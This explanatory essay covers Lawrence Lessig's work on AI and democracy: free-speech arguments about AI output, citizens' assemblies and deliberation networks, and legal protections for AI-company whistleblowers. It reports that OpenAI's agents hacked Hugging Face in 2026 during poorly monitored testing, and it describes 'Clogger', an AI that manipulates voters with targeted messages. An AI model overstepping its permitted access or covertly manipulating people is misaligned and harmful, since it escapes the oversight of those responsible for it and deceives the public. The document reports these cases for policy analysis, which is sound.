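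Most of the opposing arguments don't depend on machines having rights. Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, think the First Amendment probably protects what AI systems produce, mainly because the people who use the systems have rights to speak and to listen. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise warns that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional problems when they affect human speakers or audiences. He calls much of the subject "the law of the horse", Easterbrook's phrase, because courts can apply established principles to it. Under those principles, a law that suppresses one viewpoint is much harder to defend than a law that applies regardless of content.

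Volokh (2024) notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that even if the First Amendment protects AI statements, existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, would still apply.

The listeners' argument has some precedent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans write to the post office if they wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda. *Of Slop and Swarms*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that reaches a conclusion close to Lessig's, replies that a human still wrote the material in such cases.

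The Knight essay also proposes a test, borrowed from copyright law, for deciding which AI output counts as somebody's speech. A court would ask how much a person contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article would pass, but a campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to win votes and leaves them to write and post thousands of messages would fail. This test is clearer than Lessig's "sufficiently sophisticated" standard, which might not distinguish the two cases if both people used the same model.

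Judges have started to draw a similar line. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished AI that carries out a person's choice about what to publish from AI that a company simply tells to remove "hateful" posts. At least one federal trial court has since followed her approach and refused, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. But *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that courts shouldn't begin by asking whether the machine is a speaker, because users' right to receive its answers should count either way.

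The argument from listeners' rights applies poorly to Clogger. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates wants the answer, but Clogger's targets never asked for its messages and don't know why they are getting them. A rule that required telling them why would serve their interests as listeners. Fung and Lessig suggest a label disclosing that a machine wrote the message, or even that Clogger sent it because it was predicted to raise the chance of a particular vote by 0.0002%. They also want stronger privacy law, since Clogger would need a lot of personal data.

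In the Verge interview Lessig proposed a much stricter rule, under which every campaign treasurer would swear, under penalty of perjury, that the campaign had spent no money on AI-generated content. This would be easy to enforce against American campaigns but would do nothing about foreign governments. It would also bar a candidate with little money from paying for a chatbot to draft a leaflet, the kind of use Lessig defended in *Against AI-shaming*.

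### Protected deliberation

Lessig supports some of these rules but thinks that fixing the media through regulation is "hopeless". He compares AI's influence to radiation, which people have to shelter from. In *Protected Democracy*, Lessig (2025) calls the shelter "protected democratic deliberation". An earlier version appeared in a 2024 essay collection, which Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers* summarises. There he names two weaknesses that AI will affect: polarisation, and politicians' dependence on private money.

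The model is the citizens' assembly, a randomly selected, representative group of citizens. Members receive information on a public question that both sides accept as fair, discuss it with people they disagree with, and reach a decision. The setting offers protection because nobody needs to win an election to take part, and members get to know their opponents as ordinary people with worries like their own. Lessig points to Ireland, where assemblies recommended legalising abortion and same-sex marriage, which he believes politicians could not have proposed. Voters approved both in referendums.

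Lessig already favoured this kind of body for other reasons before generative AI existed, and his argument about AI has made the reform more urgent. In *Rendering Sensible Salient*, Lessig (2018) argued for James Fishkin's Deliberative Polling, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue.

Canada has tried assemblies on a subject close to Lessig's. Between 2020 and 2022, the Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression considered how to regulate online platforms. Their chair, Peter MacLeod, describes them in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. A lottery chose 90 people, with quotas for region, age, gender, ethnicity and income. They questioned experts, debated the options and wrote recommendations. Together they gave more than 6,000 hours, or roughly 67 each.

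The first assembly proposed a national regulator for online platforms, and the second called for more oversight of the algorithms that amplify content. Members of both then met in a third assembly, which unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations. Because of the pandemic, the first assembly had to replace six days of in-person meetings with 32 online sessions across five time zones. MacLeod says the members had few chances to talk informally and suffered from "Zoom fatigue". This is a difficulty for Lessig, who puts much of his faith in people meeting face to face.

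### Conversation networks

An assembly reaches only the people in the room. In *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025), Lessig, MIT researcher Deb Roy and former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang propose a way to spread good discussion more widely. Small groups would record their conversations and, if the participants consent, share excerpts with other groups. Two hostile groups in a town could each talk among themselves, with a facilitator, and then listen to each other's recordings. Roy, Lessig and Tang think this would work better than a public meeting where everyone speaks to impress the audience.

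Most of the tools exist but don't work together. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan project starts with meetings, then uses an online program called Polis to find where people agree, and then returns to small groups that turn the results into proposals for officials. Young people in Newark, New Jersey, record discussions and analyse them on another platform, Cortico. Deliberations.US uses Frankly to sort people into balanced video groups and measure their attitudes before and after. Roy and colleagues want open standards so that people can use a recording from one system in a discussion on another. This is a proposal about architecture in the sense Lessig used in *Code*, though they don't present it that way.

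AI would transcribe, organise and find patterns in the recordings. They say it should not make subjective judgements about what people feel or want, and that people should facilitate the conversations. They warn against an "Avatar State" in which an AI model of each citizen debates on that citizen's behalf. Keeping AI from making subjective judgements will be hard, because even a short summary involves deciding what people meant and which remarks mattered.

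### Assemblies, wider publics and power

Farrell and Han think the enthusiasm for assemblies is based on a mistaken view of democracy. People mostly take part in politics as members of groups with interests to defend, not as disinterested individuals reasoning together. Unlike assemblies, which disband when they finish, parties, unions and movements last for years, so their members learn to compromise and have a reason to accept defeat.

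Farrell and Han's example is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, white rural workers, churches and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the group's progressive Christians were furious, while other members welcomed the ruling. The group stayed together because its leaders had built relationships through years of meeting and bargaining, and in 2023 it helped to win a large package of social laws. A random sample of Minnesotans could have discussed abortion politely but would have had no such relationships. Farrell and Han worry that AI-driven targeting will weaken groups like ISAIAH by addressing supporters one at a time, and that short-lived assemblies might weaken them too.

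They still see a secondary role for citizen juries, and Lessig wants to move only parts of democracy into protected settings, so their positions are closer than they sound. But Lessig says much less about how to protect parties and movements, where most political persuasion will take place.

It is harder to decide how much authority an assembly's decision should have. If the decision binds everyone, most citizens have to obey a conclusion they had no part in reaching. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to such shortcuts. According to the description of her book quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020), skipping the work of justifying decisions to one another brings nobody closer to democracy. If the decision goes to a referendum, as in Ireland, other citizens do have to be persuaded, but the campaign takes place in the same polluted environment that Lessig wanted to escape, and Clogger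 could target the voters instead of the assembly.

A referendum can also defeat a good proposal when AI plays no part. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to design a new voting system. They agreed on a system after months of study, but the government had required 60% support in a referendum, and the proposal fell just short.

Paris has tried a third approach. In 2021, the city wrote a permanent citizens' assembly into its council's rules. In three workshops with politicians and civil servants, members who wanted to address homelessness turned 43 ideas into a bill with 20 measures, which the council passed in July 2024. Claudia Chwalisz, who describes the process in the collection by Barry and colleagues, says no major political body had directly passed an assembly's bill before. The method avoids a mass campaign, but elected politicians keep the final vote. In the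 United States, the politicians voting on an assembly's bill would still depend on private money, and a company that disliked the bill could lobby them as it does now.

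## What did Lessig do for AI company whistleblowers, and what protects them now?

Citizens and legislators can only act on dangers they know about, and much of the evidence about a new AI model comes from its developer's private tests. In 2024 Lessig began representing former OpenAI employees who wanted to discuss their concerns publicly. California has since passed a law that protects some people in their position. A broader federal bill was still pending in August 2026.

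### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused, or later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017 and that more than 500 people may have signed.

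Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement, though he stood to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to tell people about the agreement, and on May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described its terms in Vox.

Lessig, who had represented Frances Haugen, then offered Kokotajlo his services for free, and Kokotajlo recommended him to others. Lessig had 15 clients when Gazetteer SF interviewed him in June, up from 10 a week earlier, when he wrote about them for CNN.

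Lessig argued that California employment law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer can't withhold wages until the worker signs a new agreement. This would protect his clients' equity, but it wouldn't free them to say everything they knew. Kokotajlo was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Lessig said his clients were worried about being sued, and that he was considering both litigation and legislation.

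The day after the Vox article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, though Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

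Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that these promises didn't change the law, so another AI company could still write similar terms. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them. That same month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to AIWI, nobody has disclosed whether the commission acted.

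The agreements fit Lessig's 1999 framework, though he didn't describe them in its terms. A contract set the rule, and the market value of the equity made people obey it, even though a court might have refused to enforce it.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter to AI companies. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Lessig represented some of the signatories and discussed how far a right to warn should extend on a Lawfare podcast, *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024).

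The signatories' main complaint was that ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose safety test finds that users can trick a new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. The company is in a hurry to release the model, so it adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. It isn't clear that the company has broken any law, so an employee who told a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired them.

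The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

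The fourth principle is the most controversial. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they thought employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company agreed rigorous debate was needed, and mentioned an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. But the signatories had also asked for a way to reach regulators and independent experts.

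In his CNN article, Lessig compared a right to warn to the fire alarms in a school, according to AIWI. The comparison explains why people shouldn't need their employer's permission to raise an alarm. It fits mistaken warnings less well, because a false fire alarm wastes a few minutes and firefighters can soon see whether there is a fire, while outsiders can't easily check a claim about an unreleased model, and nobody can take back a trade secret once a newspaper has published it.

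Trade secrets are a serious problem for the fourth principle. A description of a weak safeguard might help an attacker, and details of how a company trains its models would help its competitors. The signatories said that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But the employee would have to judge what was necessary and whether the company's own process had failed, and a court might later disagree.

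"Risk" is also very broad. The signatories' examples ranged from worsening inequality to human extinction, so almost any objection to an AI product could count as "risk-related". That matters little in a voluntary promise not to punish critics, but a statute that lets people break confidentiality needs a narrower definition.

Employees can also be wrong or one-sided. A researcher may not know that another team has already fixed a problem, and an angry one may leave out evidence in the company's favour. The letter gave no example of a company ignoring a particular danger. When the hosts of the Hard Fork podcast pressed Kokotajlo for examples, he said his confidentiality agreement made it hard to give any, and that people could see the danger from public information anyway. His difficulty in giving examples supports the letter's complaint about such agreements, but if public information is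 enough to show the danger, there is less reason to publish secrets.

A confidential report to a regulator avoids much of this trouble, because the regulator can ask the company for the rest of the documents. So the objections apply mostly to the fourth principle and hardly to the second. The signatories answered that in 2024 no government body effectively oversaw these companies, which left the public as the only outside check.

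### The brief in Musk v. OpenAI

Lessig's clients also worried about who controlled OpenAI. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a for-profit company. By 2025 OpenAI's leaders wanted to give investors control (Reuters, *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*, 2025). Elon Musk, one of the founders, was suing to stop them.

On April 11, 2025, Lessig asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief from 12 former OpenAI employees. An amicus brief lets people outside a lawsuit offer the judge information or arguments. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that the former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them to the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was part of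 what they had signed up for. Four of them, including Kokotajlo, had also signed the Right to Warn letter.

One of the 12, Todor Markov, added a declaration in which he accused Altman of lying to employees about how much Altman knew of the exit agreements. Markov called OpenAI's charter, its published promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit, "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI didn't comment on his claims about Altman. It said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same structure Anthropic has.

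Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally sufficient to proceed, and she said the former employees' factual assertions didn't help her decide that. She did not rule on whether their account was true.

Later that April, Lessig also took the argument to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed for the plan. He and more than 30 others, including nine former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter to the two officials. According to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, they warned that if the nonprofit lost control, the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public, the charity's intended beneficiary. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

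Lessig defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in court, although the Berkman Klein Center reports that he wants more direct government regulation because AI companies are ill-equipped to govern themselves. The Right to Warn signatories had also written that special corporate structures were not enough. The nonprofit's control still gave the state some power over OpenAI when there was little other regulation, because a charity answers to public officials in a way that an ordinary company doesn't.

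In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge agreed, and Musk said he would appeal, according to Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), an interview with the winning lawyers. The lawyers say their evidence about timing largely overlapped with their evidence that he had no case, but the jury ruled only on timing, which leaves open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

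### What the law protects

SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers, but Newsom's veto ended that in 2024. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees, or to use contracts to silence them, when they report one of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk;
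- a breach of SB 53 itself, which requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

A "catastrophic risk" means roughly that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee must report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company empowered to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

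The statute covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across an alarming test result would not be covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees and weakened other safeguards.

SB 53 also helps employees outside that group, so "illusion" is too strong. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes violations of the duties SB 53 created for companies. An engineer who reported that a company had lied about its safety plan could probably rely on the older statute. Employees whose job isn't safety still lack protection when they report a danger that breaks no law.

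The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill more of the gap. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also protect those who report security flaws that might let somebody steal a model's weights. Employees could not sign these rights away, and they could take their claims to federal court instead of private arbitration. A successful claimant could get double back pay.

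The bill addresses two of the objections to the letter. It replaces "risk" with a test that already applies to federal employees, and it protects trade secrets by covering only reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials. But as Bullock and Arnold acknowledge, it probably would not cover warnings about highly speculative future harms, or anything said to journalists or watchdog groups. Much of what the signatories feared in 2024, such as losing control of a future system, might have been too speculative to qualify.

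Congress had not passed the bill by August 20, 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to expand the proposals before them. The paper also describes how hard retaliation is to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes a little easier for the employees it covers, because once they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove it would have fired them anyway.

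Congress could also weaken California's protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft that became public in September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. Unless Congress exempted SB 53's whistleblower clauses or passed its own, employees could have less protection than they do now.

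### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had investigated that summer's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the hack.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a research leader's internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages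 switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company objected to the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Both deny leaking. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and says she was unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

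The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Many people turn on disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also erases the record that could have cleared the researchers. The facts of Wang's case are less disputed, and the question is whether they were the real reason for firing her.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill fits the case well. SB 53 probably covers safety researchers who investigate a hack, and it would protect a warning to a manager with authority to act if the danger was great enough. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, so it would not obviously cover conversations with METR or Redwood. The federal bill has the same limit. To win under either, the researchers would probably have to show that OpenAI fired them for what they said inside the company or to the government.

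Protection from retaliation also doesn't make a company act on a warning. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals on October 29. Constantin reports that they said two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. The hack happened even though those employees had used the internal route that both SB 53 and the federal bill favour.

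### The White House accord

Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four voluntary commitments by AI companies. One was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but because it is voluntary, an employee can't sue a company for breaking it.

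In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and they side with the fired researchers. If OpenAI's account is true, the firings don't contradict its promise, because a company can share information through approved channels and still punish people who bypass them. However, evaluators who hear only from approved channels learn only what the company wants them to know.

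Any outside auditor will need candid answers from employees like Korbak. Legislators could protect those answers just by adding auditors to the list of people who can receive a protected report. This wouldn't expose trade secrets to the public, since auditors can be required to keep them confidential.
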